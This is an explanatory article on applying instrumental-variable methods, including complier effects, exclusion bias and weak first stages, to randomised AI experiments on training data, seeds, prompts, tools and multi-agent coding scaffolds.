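# Randomised training data, seeds, prompts and scaffolds as instruments for explaining capability changes in AI models

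## What is an instrument, and when does a randomised AI experiment need one?

An instrumental variable, or instrument, changes whether a unit receives a treatment and has no other influence on the outcome. Researchers use instruments to estimate the effect of a treatment they cannot assign themselves. Econometricians developed the method from the 1920s onwards, largely to study markets, where buyers and sellers, rather than an experimenter, set prices. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) describes one example, Kathryn Graddy's study of New York's Fulton fish market. Storms at sea make whiting scarce and expensive, but they give buyers no obvious reason to want more or less of it at a given price. On stormy days the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher and the logarithm of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in log quantity by the change in log price gives about −1.1,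 an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price.

In the 1990s economists and statisticians applied the same ratio to randomised experiments in which people do not always do what the experimenter assigned. AI experiments are often similar. A laboratory can randomise the data a model trains on, the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the prompt, or the scaffold (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions). When a score then rises, the laboratory usually wants to know why, and randomisation answers only part of that question.

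### The effect of assignment and the effect of uptake

Suppose a laboratory trains forty small models and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to add a dataset of mathematical proofs whose authors check each step. The average score of the models with the dataset, minus the average score of those without it, estimates the effect of adding the dataset. The laboratory can make this estimate without an instrument or a theory of how the dataset works. Medical statisticians call this effect of assignment the intention-to-treat effect. If the laboratory only has to decide whether to include the dataset next time, it needs no further analysis.

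The laboratory needs an instrument when it asks whether scores rose because the models learned to check their own steps, and how much a model gains by checking. The laboratory did not assign checking. Only some models may pick up the habit from the dataset, and they may differ from the others in ways that also affect their scores. In this kind of analysis, checking is the "uptake", meaning the behaviour whose effect the laboratory wants to measure and which assignment influences but does not determine.

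The two questions are easy to confuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials that randomise people rather than models, defines these trials as measuring the effect of "AI access or use". An experimenter can assign access, but participants decide whether to use the AI.

Z stands for assignment, D for uptake and Y for the score. The cases below are invented, with one for each thing a laboratory might randomise.

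| What varies | Unit | Assignment (Z) | Uptake (D) | Score (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | One training run | Self-checking proofs in the data, or not | The trained model checks its steps | Accuracy on new mathematics problems |
| Seed | One training recipe (model size, learning rate and so on) | Seed A or seed B for the order of the data | The model has acquired a particular internal skill by a fixed point in training | Accuracy on tasks that should draw on the skill |
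| Prompt | One question | An instruction to reason at length, or a neutral instruction | The reasoning runs past 1,000 words | Whether the answer is correct |
| Scaffold | One attempt at a task | A tool within the agent's reach, or not | The agent calls the tool | Whether the attempt succeeds |

The effect of assignment matters in its own right much more in some of these rows than in others. A company deciding whether to ship a tool cares about the effect of shipping it, including when the tool goes unused. The same is true of the dataset, and of a prompt the company plans to deploy. But hardly anyone cares whether seed A beats seed B. Researchers who compare seeds are interested only in the skill that one seed happened to produce sooner, just as the fish market researchers were not interested in storms for their own sake.

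An experimenter who can set uptake directly does not need an instrument either. A developer can often force a tool call or cap the length of the reasoning, and can then randomise that setting itself. But forced use may not have the same effect as chosen use. Forcing a calculator call on a history question, for example, reveals little about how calculators affect performance on questions where an agent would choose to use one. And experimenters usually cannot directly set whether a model has a skill that must emerge in training. An instrument might be useful in both situations.

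### Potential outcomes and the five conditions

The modern treatment starts from potential outcomes, the values a unit would show under each possible assignment. For unit i, let Dᵢ(1) be its uptake if assigned to the change and Dᵢ(0) its uptake if not. Let Yᵢ(z, d) be its score under assignment z and uptake d. An ordinary trial reveals a unit's behaviour under only one assignment. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) explains that researchers therefore cannot infer effects for individuals, so they compare group averages instead. AI experiments are a partial exception, because if a model's output is fully deterministic, an experimenter can run the same task from the same starting state under both assignments and observe both results. Most agents sample their words at random, however, so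 two attempts also differ for reasons unrelated to the assignment.

*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) showed what an instrument can identify when effects differ between units. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) set the argument within the potential-outcomes framework. The argument needs five conditions, and a random number generator meets only one of them, random assignment.

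Independence means that assignment is unrelated to what each unit would do and score under either assignment:

Zᵢ ⊥ (Yᵢ(0,0), Yᵢ(0,1), Yᵢ(1,0), Yᵢ(1,1), Dᵢ(0), Dᵢ(1)).

Random assignment ensures this condition holds, as long as nobody discards or reshuffles runs afterwards. Estimating the effect of assignment requires only this condition and the next one.

No interference means that a unit's uptake and score depend only on its own assignment: Dᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ) = Dᵢ(zᵢ), and likewise for Yᵢ. Imbens cites a job-training experiment by Crépon and colleagues in which the scale of the programme in a local labour market substantially changed its average effect, presumably because trainees compete for the same jobs. Agents that write to a shared memory could also violate this condition.

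Exclusion means that assignment affects the score only through uptake:

Yᵢ(0, d) = Yᵢ(1, d) for d = 0 and d = 1.

Imbens regards the exclusion restriction as the most critical of the conditions and usually the most disputed. Randomisation does not guarantee it, as Imbens and Angrist pointed out at the outset. If a tool's description hints at how to solve the task, an agent can benefit from being offered the tool without ever calling it. Any such direct effect, written γ, enters the estimate as if uptake had caused it.

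The first stage is the effect of assignment on uptake, and it must not be zero:

π = E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] ≠ 0.

The experimenter can check this from the data, which record uptake in both arms. In practice π has to be well away from zero, because the method divides by it.

Monotonicity means that assignment never pushes a unit's uptake the wrong way:

Dᵢ(1) ≥ Dᵢ(0) for every i.

An experiment that observes each unit under only one assignment cannot confirm monotonicity. Imbens finds the assumption believable when assignment works as an incentive or a permission, since few units become less likely to do something because they are allowed to. It is much less believable when assignment determines which of two people decides, each by their own criteria. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One may admit more people overall but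 reject some whom the other would have admitted. Random seeds look more like the two officials than like a permission, because seed A may produce the skill in more recipes overall while seed B produces it in a few where A fails.

### Compliers and the Wald ratio

Each unit is one of four types, depending on whether it would take up the treatment under each assignment. Compliers take it up only when assigned, never-takers do not take it up under either assignment, and always-takers take it up under both. Defiers do the opposite of what assignment encourages, and monotonicity is the assumption that there are none. Imbens notes that defining these types presupposes that each unit has a fixed response to each assignment. For an agent that samples its output, the natural fix is to count the random draw as part of the unit, so that being a complier is a property of a particular attempt rather than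 a permanent trait of the model or the task.

Uptake is one-sided when units outside the assigned group cannot take up the treatment. An agent without the tool cannot call it, so Dᵢ(0) = 0 for every run. This rules out always-takers and defiers, so monotonicity holds automatically. Uptake is often more complicated in trials with people. The 2026 guidelines list control-group members who use a model without permission among the threats to such studies, and this makes uptake two-sided.

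The Wald ratio is the effect of assignment on the score divided by the first stage. Under the five conditions it equals the average effect of uptake among compliers, and the proof is short. Exclusion means that a unit's score depends on its uptake alone, so Yᵢ(z, d) reduces to Yᵢ(d). Independence means that each arm's average is what all the units would have averaged in that arm. So

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Yᵢ(Dᵢ(1)) − Yᵢ(Dᵢ(0))] = E[(Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)) × (Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0))].

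For never-takers and always-takers the last factor is zero, and they drop out. Monotonicity removes defiers, whose factor would be −1. Compliers have a factor of 1, which leaves

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | complier] × Pr(complier).

By the same reasoning the first stage is just the share of compliers: π = E[Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0)] = Pr(complier). Since π is not zero, we can divide:

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / π = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | complier].

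If defiers exist, assignment can have zero average effect even when uptake helps every complier and defier. For example, if 40% of units are compliers who gain 10 points from uptake and 20% are defiers who gain 20, the effect of assignment is 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. With defiers present, the ratio is a weighted difference between the effects in the two groups, which de Chaisemartin (2017) warns could be a very misleading measure. A few defiers among many compliers distort the ratio only slightly.

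Bloom's *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (1984) had dealt with one-sided uptake a decade earlier, for social programmes in which some people assigned a place never turn up. MDRC's *Accounting for “No-Shows” in Randomized Experiments* (2000), a workshop handout based on Bloom's paper, explains the idea with simple arithmetic. Suppose 100 people assigned a place on a programme average 80 points on a test, and 100 controls average 75. The programme group scores 500 points more in total, or 5 points per person assigned a place. If only half of them attended, and an unused place had no effect, the whole 500-point gain came from the 50 who attended, which is 10 points each.

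The argument depends on the second "if". *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1998) states this condition exactly: the no-shows in the programme group must have the same mean outcome as the people in the control group who would have been no-shows. This is plausible for patients who leave a drug trial before the first dose. It usually fails for people who attend for a few weeks and then quit, because they received part of the treatment but the calculation counts them as having received none.

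AI experiments have the same problem whenever the experimenter turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. In the prompt example above, uptake (D) means reasoning for more than 1,000 words. An instruction that lengthens the reasoning on some questions from 300 words to 900 leaves D at zero for those questions but may still change the answers, so part of the effect of longer reasoning bypasses D. In simulated clinical trials, Papazoglou and colleagues found that the instrumental estimate was unbiased for compliers when compliance was all or nothing. With partial compliance it was biased, and in some scenarios it performed worse than an analysis that excluded people who had not followed their assignment.

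Imbens reanalyses an experiment by McDonald, Hiu and Tierney (1992) on influenza vaccination, in which some patients in both groups were vaccinated. The researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. This resembles a prompt experiment because the recipient can decide whether to follow the suggestion. Among 2,861 patients, the estimated shares are 18.9% always-takers, 69.2% never-takers and 11.9% compliers. The letter cut flu-related hospital stays by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. Dividing by 0.119 gives a reduction of 12.5 points among compliers, but it also raises the standard error to 9.0, so the estimate is still noisy. The exclusion restriction may also fail, since a doctor who has read the letter might also tell patients to keep away from people with flu.

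### An invented example: offering an agent a tool

In this made-up example, an agent makes 2,000 attempts at a set of tasks. A random half of the attempts have access to a tool, such as a code interpreter, and the other half do not.

| Runs | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered, used the tool | 600 | 400 | 66.7% |
| Offered, did not use it | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All offered runs | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |
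| Not offered | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Of the offered runs, 40% use the tool and succeed, and another 16% succeed without using it. Their success rate is therefore 56%, compared with 50% for the other runs, so the effect of assignment is 6 percentage points. The first stage is 0.6, because 60% of the offered runs use the tool and none of the others can. The Wald ratio is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. If the five conditions hold, using the tool raises the success rate by 10 points on runs where the agent would use it if offered it. With this many runs the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 17 points.

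Someone with only the log files of the offered runs would probably compare the first two rows, 66.7% against 40%, and conclude that the tool added 26.7 percentage points. But the agent chose when to use the tool, and it may well have used it mainly on tasks it already understood well enough to code. In that case, the runs with and without tool use would have had different success rates even if the tool had been unavailable.

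If exclusion holds, the runs without the offer show how much would-be users and would-be non-users differ. Because the offer was randomised, about 400 of those 1,000 runs would have ignored the tool if offered it. The offer makes no difference to such runs, so they succeed 40% of the time here too, which accounts for 160 of the 500 successes. The other 340 successes come from the 600 runs that would have used the tool, a success rate of 56.7%. Would-be users were therefore 16.7 points ahead of would-be non-users even without the tool. Adding the 10-point effect of using the tool gives the 26.7-point gap in the logs.

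Comparing the 600 users with all 1,000 runs without the offer is no better. It gives 66.7 − 50 = 16.7 points, which equals the head start just calculated only by coincidence, and it compares a favourable selection of runs with an unselected group. The MDRC handout advises against this comparison because nobody can identify the users' counterparts among the controls. The Wald ratio avoids this problem by rescaling the difference between the two full randomised groups.

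All of this assumes exclusion. If the offer itself changes the success rate in runs that never call the tool, 40% is the wrong rate to carry across to the other arm, and 10 points is the wrong effect. The 6 points would still be the effect of making the tool available, by whatever route.

### Whose effect is it?

The 10-point effect is an average over compliers, and the experiment does not provide a comparable estimate for the other 40% of runs. Those runs succeed 40% of the time without the tool. If the agent had used it, they might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the effect on them could be anywhere between −40 and +60 points. The average effect over all runs of using the tool every time is therefore between −10 and +30 points, even if every condition holds and there is no sampling error. In the influenza study, which had few compliers, the corresponding range for the whole population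 is −24 to +64 points, which is almost uninformative.

Some researchers have concluded that an average effect over compliers is not worth having. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton on this effect, usually called the local average treatment effect (LATE): "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". The statistician David Freedman wanted analysts to report the effect of assignment first, since randomisation alone justifies it. Imbens replies that instruments are for second-best situations, and compares the complier effect to the result of a drug trial that happened to enrol only men. Researchers should report that result for men and admit that it leaves women out. Imbens concedes that the comparison makes the complier effect look slightly better than it is, because we can tell who the men are but not who the compliers are.

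In AI experiments it is surely sensible to report both numbers, with the effect of assignment first. The objection is also weaker in the one-sided tool case. The compliers there are the runs in which the agent uses the tool when offered it, and a developer can identify them from the logs of the offered arm. They are also the runs in which the tool will matter once it ships. The compliers are much harder to describe for a prompt that lengthens some answers that might have been long anyway, or a seed that produces a skill in some recipes, and it is less clear who would want to know the effect on them.

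Applying the figure to other tasks or models requires a further assumption, roughly that the effect is the same for the new compliers. Angrist, in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, calls attempts to get from complier effects to population effects "inherently speculative", even with the population held fixed. In AI work the population rarely stays fixed, and which runs are compliers depends on the agent, the tasks and the wording of the offer. A more insistent tool description leads the agent to use the tool on runs where it otherwise wouldn't have. Harder tasks change both how often the agent seeks help and how much the help improves its results. If a successor model calls the tool on 95% of its runs, most of the runs where its predecessor didn't use the tool are now compliers. Those runs had the lowest success rates, and the original experiment didn't measure the tool's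 effect on them.

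## How wrong is the estimate when exclusion fails?

The 10-point estimate in the tool example depends on exclusion. If the offer also has a direct effect, for instance through a hint in the tool's description, the estimate is off by at least the size of that effect, and often by much more.

### The bias when effects are constant

The simplest model gives every unit the same effects:

Y = α + βD + γZ + ε.

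Here β is the effect of uptake, γ is the direct effect of assignment, and ε is everything else that affects the score, including whatever makes some units likelier both to take up and to succeed. Randomisation gives ε the same average in both arms. Assignment raises average uptake by π, so it raises the average score by βπ through uptake and by γ directly:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = βπ + γ.

Dividing by π gives the Wald ratio, β + γ/π, so the bias is γ/π. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) derives a bias of the same form for a continuous instrument with a curved relationship to uptake.

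The estimate magnifies the instrument's direct effect because every run receives that effect, but the ratio divides the total among the compliers alone. In 100 runs, a direct effect of 2 percentage points produces two extra successes. If the instrument leads 60 of the runs to use the tool, dividing the two successes among them adds 3.3 points to the tool's estimated effect. If it leads only five runs to use the tool, the same two successes add 40 points.

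As long as assignment increases uptake, the bias has the same sign as γ. A hint in the tool's description raises the estimate, while a long description that crowds out other useful text lowers it and can reverse its sign. If using the tool adds 5 points and 20% of runs use it, a direct effect of −1 point lowers the estimate to zero, and a direct effect of −2 points lowers it to −5.

### The bias when effects differ between units

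A hint probably helps on some tasks more than others, so constant effects are a convenience. With one-sided uptake we can do without them. Let Δᵢ = Yᵢ(1, Dᵢ(1)) − Yᵢ(0, 0) be the difference that assignment makes to unit i's score by any route, and let δ₀ be its average among units that do not take up when assigned. The effect of assignment is then a weighted average:

E[Δ] = π × E[Δ | complier] + (1 − π) × δ₀.

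Dividing by π shows what the Wald ratio contains:

E[Δ] / π = E[Δ | complier] + δ₀(1 − π)/π.

Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCollab*, derived this result for teams of coding agents. An experimenter can assign a team, but the lead agent may do all the work alone, so uptake means that the team actually formed. They ran a single agent and several kinds of team on the same 36 tasks, so they could estimate δ₀ from the tasks where the team did not form. The Wald ratio differed from their direct estimate for compliers by 17.6 points when 47.2% of teams formed, by 3.7 points at 75%, and by at most 2.9 points above 90%. These gaps equal δ₀(1 − π)/π by construction, so they illustrate the formula rather than test it. In one set-up the estimate of δ₀ was −50 points, but the gap was only 2.9 points because the team failed to form on only two tasks.

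Low uptake makes the bias larger. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulated an experiment with 15% compliers, where assignment had an effect size of 0.50 on compliers and 0.20 on everyone else. The formula gives a Wald ratio of 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.85/0.15 = 1.63, more than three times the effect on compliers. The bias fell when a background variable predicted who would comply, because the analysis could then focus on groups with more compliers. A laboratory could similarly focus on the kinds of task where its agent usually calls the tool, but the estimate would then apply only to those tasks.

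### Why the two formulas agree

The two biases, γ/π and δ₀(1 − π)/π, measure the error against different targets. β is the effect of using the tool. E[Δ | complier] is the effect of offering the tool to runs that use it, which includes anything the offer does for those runs directly. With constant effects it equals β + γ, and δ₀ equals γ, so

(β + γ/π) − (β + γ) = γ(1 − π)/π.

The same reconciliation works when effects differ. Imagine offering a complier the tool but blocking its calls. Its score would change by Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0), the direct effect, and unblocking the calls would then add Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(1, 0), the effect of use. If γ_c is the average direct effect among compliers, the Wald ratio exceeds the average effect of use among compliers by

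γ_c + δ₀(1 − π)/π = [πγ_c + (1 − π)δ₀] / π.

The expression in square brackets is the average direct effect over all units, so the bias is still γ/π, where γ is now that average.

A laboratory that shows δ₀ is zero can interpret the Wald ratio as the effect of the offer on runs that use the tool. But if the description also helps those runs directly, the ratio still overstates the effect of using the tool by γ_c.

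### The tool example with a direct effect

Suppose that in the invented experiment the offer directly adds 2 points to the success rate of every run. The data are the same as before, so the Wald ratio is still 10 points. But the effect of using the tool is now 10 − 2/0.6 = 6.7 points, and the effect of assignment among compliers is 10 − 2 × 0.4/0.6 = 8.7 points.

Counting successes gives the same answer. Runs that would ignore the tool succeed 40% of the time with the offer. The offer itself adds 2 points, so they must succeed 38% of the time without it. They therefore account for 152 of the 500 successes in the arm without the offer. The other 348 come from the 600 runs that would have used the tool, so those runs succeed 58% of the time. With the offer, such runs succeed 66.7% of the time, which is 8.7 points higher. The offer itself adds 2 of those points, and using the tool adds 6.7.

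The next table keeps the 2-point direct effect and varies the share of runs that use the tool.

| Share using the tool (π) | Error as an estimate of the effect of use (γ/π) | Error as an estimate of the effect of assignment among compliers (γ(1 − π)/π) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 |
| 5% | 40 | 38 |

### When an ordinary regression is closer to the truth

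The obvious alternative to an instrument is to regress scores on uptake, holding assignment fixed. With one-sided uptake this compares users with non-users in the offered arm. Both groups received the offer, so a constant direct effect cancels out. The bias is instead the head start, h, that would-be users have over would-be non-users. The instrumental estimate is the more biased of the two when

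|γ|/π > |h|, or equivalently |γ| > π|h|.

With a head start of 20 points and 60% uptake, the regression does better only if the direct effect exceeds 12 points, but with 10% uptake that threshold falls to 2 points. *Choosing the Right Approach at the Right Time* (2023) compares the two methods analytically and similarly finds that a strong instrument can remain useful despite a moderate failure of exclusion.

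Nobody knows h or γ in a real experiment, but the two estimates together narrow the possibilities. In the tool example, the Wald ratio is 10 points and the regression estimate, the gap between users and non-users, is 26.7. The regression is closer to the truth only if the real effect of use is above the midpoint, 18.3 points. Preferring it therefore means believing that offering the tool directly lowers the success rate by more than 5 points. Huang and McCartan (2025) argue more generally, in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, that choosing one method implies a belief about how badly the assumptions of the others fail.

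*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 articles containing 70 instrumental designs. The instrumental estimate was larger in magnitude than the regression estimate in 68 of the designs, and at least five times as large in 24, even though researchers usually adopt instruments because they expect regression to exaggerate the effect. In studies without randomised instruments, the gap tended to be greatest where the first stage was weakest, as it would be if the bias were γ/π. Lal and colleagues mainly blame failures of independence or exclusion, but accept that measurement error and effects that vary across units may contribute.

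The pattern almost disappeared in the randomised experiments. This is mildly encouraging for AI research, but randomisation only ensures independence. The result is therefore weak evidence about exclusion in an experiment where the assignment is itself text that the model reads.

### Weak first stages

A small first stage makes the estimate unreliable even when exclusion holds, because the experimenter divides by an estimate of π. Training runs take much more compute than attempts at a task, so experimenters can do fewer of them, and this problem mostly affects experiments on training data and seeds.

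In the earlier example, half of the forty small models were trained on self-checking proofs. Suppose six of those twenty models check their steps, compared with three of the other twenty. The estimated first stage is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.13. If average scores differ by 3 points, the Wald ratio is 20 points. If only four of the models trained on the proofs checked their steps, the same 3-point difference would give a ratio of 60 points.

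The estimate also moves towards the confounded one. Some training recipes produce models that both check their steps and score well for other reasons. Chance puts more of these recipes in one arm than the other, which shifts the difference in uptake and the difference in scores together. If the dataset has no effect on checking, the ratio reflects only these chance imbalances, and it tends to reproduce the association between checking and scores that the experiment was supposed to avoid. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, show that when π is zero the median bias of the instrumental estimate equals the bias of the confounded regression. They use the median because the mean is undefined. *Bias due to participant overlap in two‐sample Mendelian randomization* explains that this is because the denominator has a small chance of being arbitrarily close to zero. In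 the survival data simulated in *Multiplicative versus additive modelling of causal effects using instrumental variables*, methods that used a valid but very weak instrument could be more biased than naive methods when confounding was mild.

The usual measure of strength is the first-stage F statistic. For a single instrument it is the squared ratio of the estimated first stage to its standard error:

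F = (π̂ / SE(π̂))².

An instrument with no effect on uptake has an F of about 1 on average. F is 1.3 in the forty-model example and about 1,500 in the tool example. Many researchers require F to exceed 10. According to Lal and colleagues, this threshold came from simulations and is meant to keep the worst-case bias within a tenth of the regression's bias and the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test below 15%.

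The threshold is a poor way to filter results. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* points out that F varies widely between datasets generated by the same process. Angrist and Kolesár show that discarding results with a low F usually makes the bias worse, because F tends to be high in the samples with the largest chance imbalances. Screening only on whether the estimated first stage has the expected sign roughly halves the median bias.

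Angrist and Kolesár see little reason to worry about a weak instrument when it is the only one. The standard error grows as the first stage shrinks, so the confidence interval usually widens enough to compensate. They calculate that a conventional 95% interval misses the truth at most 10% of the time unless the unexplained parts of uptake and score have a correlation above 0.76. In three well-known economic studies, the estimated correlation was at most 0.47. It could be higher in training experiments if the same features of a recipe determine both whether a model acquires a skill and how well it scores. Their calculation also relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with twenty models in each arm.

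### Anderson-Rubin intervals

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin's 1949 method avoids dividing by the estimated first stage. The analyst picks a candidate value b for the effect of uptake and subtracts b × D from each unit's score. If b is the true effect and exclusion holds, the adjusted scores have the same expected value in both arms. The analyst tests for a difference, repeats the test for every possible b, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. Londschien (2025), in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, proves that the test is valid in large samples whether the instrument is weak or strong. A laboratory with only a few runs can do the same test without a normal approximation by reshuffling the assignment labels, if it assumes a constant effect.

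In the tool example, the Anderson-Rubin interval is about 3 to 17 points, the same as the conventional one. In the forty-model example it is infinitely long, as it always is at the 95% level when F is below about 4. If we cannot rule out a first stage of zero, we cannot put limits on the effect of uptake. Even with a stronger instrument, at an F of 16, Angrist and Kolesár find that the Anderson-Rubin interval is 15% to 32% longer than the conventional one.

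The Anderson-Rubin test of b = 0 is a test of whether assignment changed the average score. Angrist and Kolesár therefore doubt that anyone could argue convincingly for a significant effect of uptake without a detectable effect of assignment.

### What more runs can fix

More runs reduce the standard error of the first stage, so a weak but valid instrument becomes a strong one and the estimate approaches the true effect. They don't reduce the bias γ/π, because neither γ nor π depends on the number of runs. Anderson-Rubin intervals have the same problem. With a direct effect, the adjusted scores match at b = β + γ/π, so adding runs narrows the interval around that value instead of β.

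If the laboratory repeats the tool experiment with 200,000 runs instead of 2,000, the 95% interval shrinks from roughly 3–17 points to roughly 9.3–10.7. If the offer has a direct effect of 2 points, the true effect of use is 6.7 points, which the original interval contains and the new one excludes. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) calls such an estimator "confidently wrong". *The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (2026) shows the same problem in simulations. Four estimators that ignored a direct effect had biases of about 2.1 to 3.3 at all five sample sizes, while the bias of one that allowed for it fell from 0.024 to 0.007.

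A high F doesn't prevent this bias either, since it can come from a large sample rather than high uptake. Ghose Chowdhury held F at 100 and increased the sample from 100 to 10,000, which meant reducing π from about 0.7 to 0.1. The bias from an unchanged direct effect rose from 0.052 to 0.398. Experiments on prompts and scaffolds can easily combine a high F with low uptake because it is easy to run many attempts. With 10,000 attempts in each arm and a tool that the agent calls 10% of the time, F is above 1,000, but a 2-point direct effect still adds 20 points to the estimated effect of using the tool.

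## Can a randomly assigned scaffold serve as an instrument?

A scaffold is the software around a model, including its tools, roles and memory, and the control code that decides what happens next. Scaffolds are convenient instruments because a laboratory can swap one for another without retraining the model, run many attempts under each, and check the logs to see whether the model used what the scaffold offered. However, a scaffold can violate the exclusion restriction. A model reads about its tools or teammates before it uses them, so the scaffold can change an attempt even when the model uses none of them.

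### A team of coding agents

Hsu and colleagues used this method to test whether a team of coding agents beats a single agent. In their standard team, a lead agent receives the task and submits the final code. It can hand work to two coders, each with a separate copy of the code, but doesn't have to. The score is whether the submitted code passes the tests, and uptake again means that the team actually formed.

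They measure uptake from event logs, which record every model call, tool call and message together with the agent responsible. The software enforces four of the six parts of their definition of collaboration, such as each agent's tool permissions. In practice, a run counts as collaboration if both coders spent tokens and produced at least one output. A single-agent run has no coders, so it cannot count as collaboration, and uptake is one-sided.

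The experiment used 36 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. Each task ran once under each configuration, rather than being randomly assigned to one. This paired design ensures that neither arm gets easier tasks by chance, and it makes the last two columns of the table below possible. Results can still vary by chance because the agents sample their output.

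The table compares four versions of the team with the single agent, in percentage points. In the first, the instructions are open, so the lead agent decides whether to share the work. The second adds two sentences stating each agent's token budget and how many tokens a single agent typically uses. In the third, mandatory instructions tell the lead to leave the programming to the coders. In the fourth, the read-only version, the instructions are open, but the lead can only read files and adopt a coder's work.

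| Team | Runs where the team formed | Effect of assignment | Wald ratio | Difference where the team formed | Difference on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open instructions | 17 of 36 (47.2%) | +5.6 | +11.8 | −5.9 | +15.8 |
| Open, budget stated | 27 of 36 (75.0%) | 0 | 0 | −3.7 | +11.1 |
| Mandatory instructions | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | +2.8 | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Read-only lead | 34 of 36 (94.4%) | −16.7 | −17.6 | −14.7 | −50.0 |

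The single agent solved 25 tasks and the team scaffold with open instructions solved 27. The Wald ratio attributes both extra successes to the 17 runs where a team formed, which gives 2/17, or 11.8 percentage points. But the team scaffold solved one fewer of those 17 tasks than the single agent, and three more of the other 19. The whole gain came from tasks where no team formed, so Hsu and colleagues conclude that 11.8 points should not be read as the effect on runs that collaborated.

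The team set-up could help in several ways even without a full team. The lead agent has different instructions from the single agent, and planning how to divide a task might help it even if it then does everything itself. Some of the other 19 runs also involved partial collaboration, because a run in which only one coder worked counts as no uptake.

The differences rest on too few tasks to choose between these explanations. The team and the single agent got different results on only four of the 36 tasks. When Hsu and colleagues reran the single agent unchanged, its result flipped on five tasks (13.9%), slightly more than the four on which it differed from the team. The +15.8 points come from three tasks and the −5.9 points from only one, so even the sign of the second figure is uncertain.

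They later extended the experiment to 72 tasks. The team with open instructions solved 46 and the single agent solved 40. This is somewhat better evidence that the team set-up helps, although a difference this large would still arise by chance about 11% of the time. The team formed on 39 tasks, so the Wald ratio rises to 15.4 points. The ratio still treats all of the effect of assignment as due to collaboration, although a larger effect doesn't show which runs it came from.

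### What counts as uptake?

In five of the 36 runs with open instructions, the lead agent had started to delegate but hit a limit before both coders had done any work. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether the agents in those runs would have collaborated. Hsu and colleagues count them as not collaborating. Counting all five as collaborating would raise uptake from 17 runs to 22, or 61.1%, and lower the Wald ratio from 11.8 points to 9.1. The effect of assignment would still be 5.6 points, because it doesn't depend on how the runs are classified.

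If the logs miss some uptake, the estimated first stage will be too small and the Wald ratio too large. In the invented tool example, the ratio would have been 12 points instead of 10 if the logs had recorded the tool in only 50% of offered runs. Runs with unrecorded tool use would also be counted as non-users, so any benefit from the tool in those runs would look like a direct effect of the offer.

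A run can also be wrongly labelled as collaborative. In one run that Hsu and colleagues traced, the lead agent briefed both coders and then worked alone until it ran out of tokens. The coders started only after it had stopped, so their work never reached the code that the benchmark graded. Hsu and colleagues' rule appears to count this as collaboration because both coders ran. A stricter rule might require the lead to have read the coders' work, but then runs where the lead ignored that work would count as non-uptake, even though the coders had used up time. No definition avoids such errors entirely when collaboration is a matter of degree.

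### Pushing harder changes the treatment

Low uptake magnifies any direct effect, so one remedy is to strengthen the scaffold's instructions. Making them mandatory raised uptake to 91.7%, and the Wald ratio then matched the paired difference on tasks where the team formed. This agreement is weak evidence, because the mandatory team and the single agent disagreed on just one task, and with so few non-collaborating runs the two figures could hardly have differed much.

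The read-only team had the highest uptake of the four, at 94.4%, and did worst, solving 19 tasks, six fewer than the single agent. With uptake that high, runs where the team did not form can add little bias, so apart from sampling error, the estimate of −17.6 points is probably close to the team's effect on the runs where it forms. That effect can't be attributed to collaboration, because the lead agent had also lost the ability to edit files or run code, which could easily lower the success rate by itself.

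A laboratory can therefore raise uptake either by encouraging the agent or by removing its alternatives, and both may change the quality of the attempt. Removing alternatives is more worrying. A lead agent that delegates because it can't edit files is behaving differently from one that chooses to delegate, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

### Keeping only the runs that used the tool

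Someone who doubts the Wald ratio might prefer to look only at runs where the agent used the tool. Simply comparing these with runs where it didn't has the selection problem described earlier, because agents choose when to use a tool. Pairing each run that used the tool with the run of the same task without the tool seems to solve this problem, because the difficulty of the task cancels out.

In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) uses a coin-flip example to show that this is not enough. Suppose all tasks are identical and an agent has a 50% chance of solving each one with or without a library of advice, so the library has no effect. But the agent happens to consult the library in exactly the attempts that are going to succeed. The paired comparison then shows a 50-percentage-point benefit, because every run that consulted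 the library succeeds, while the paired runs without it succeed half the time.

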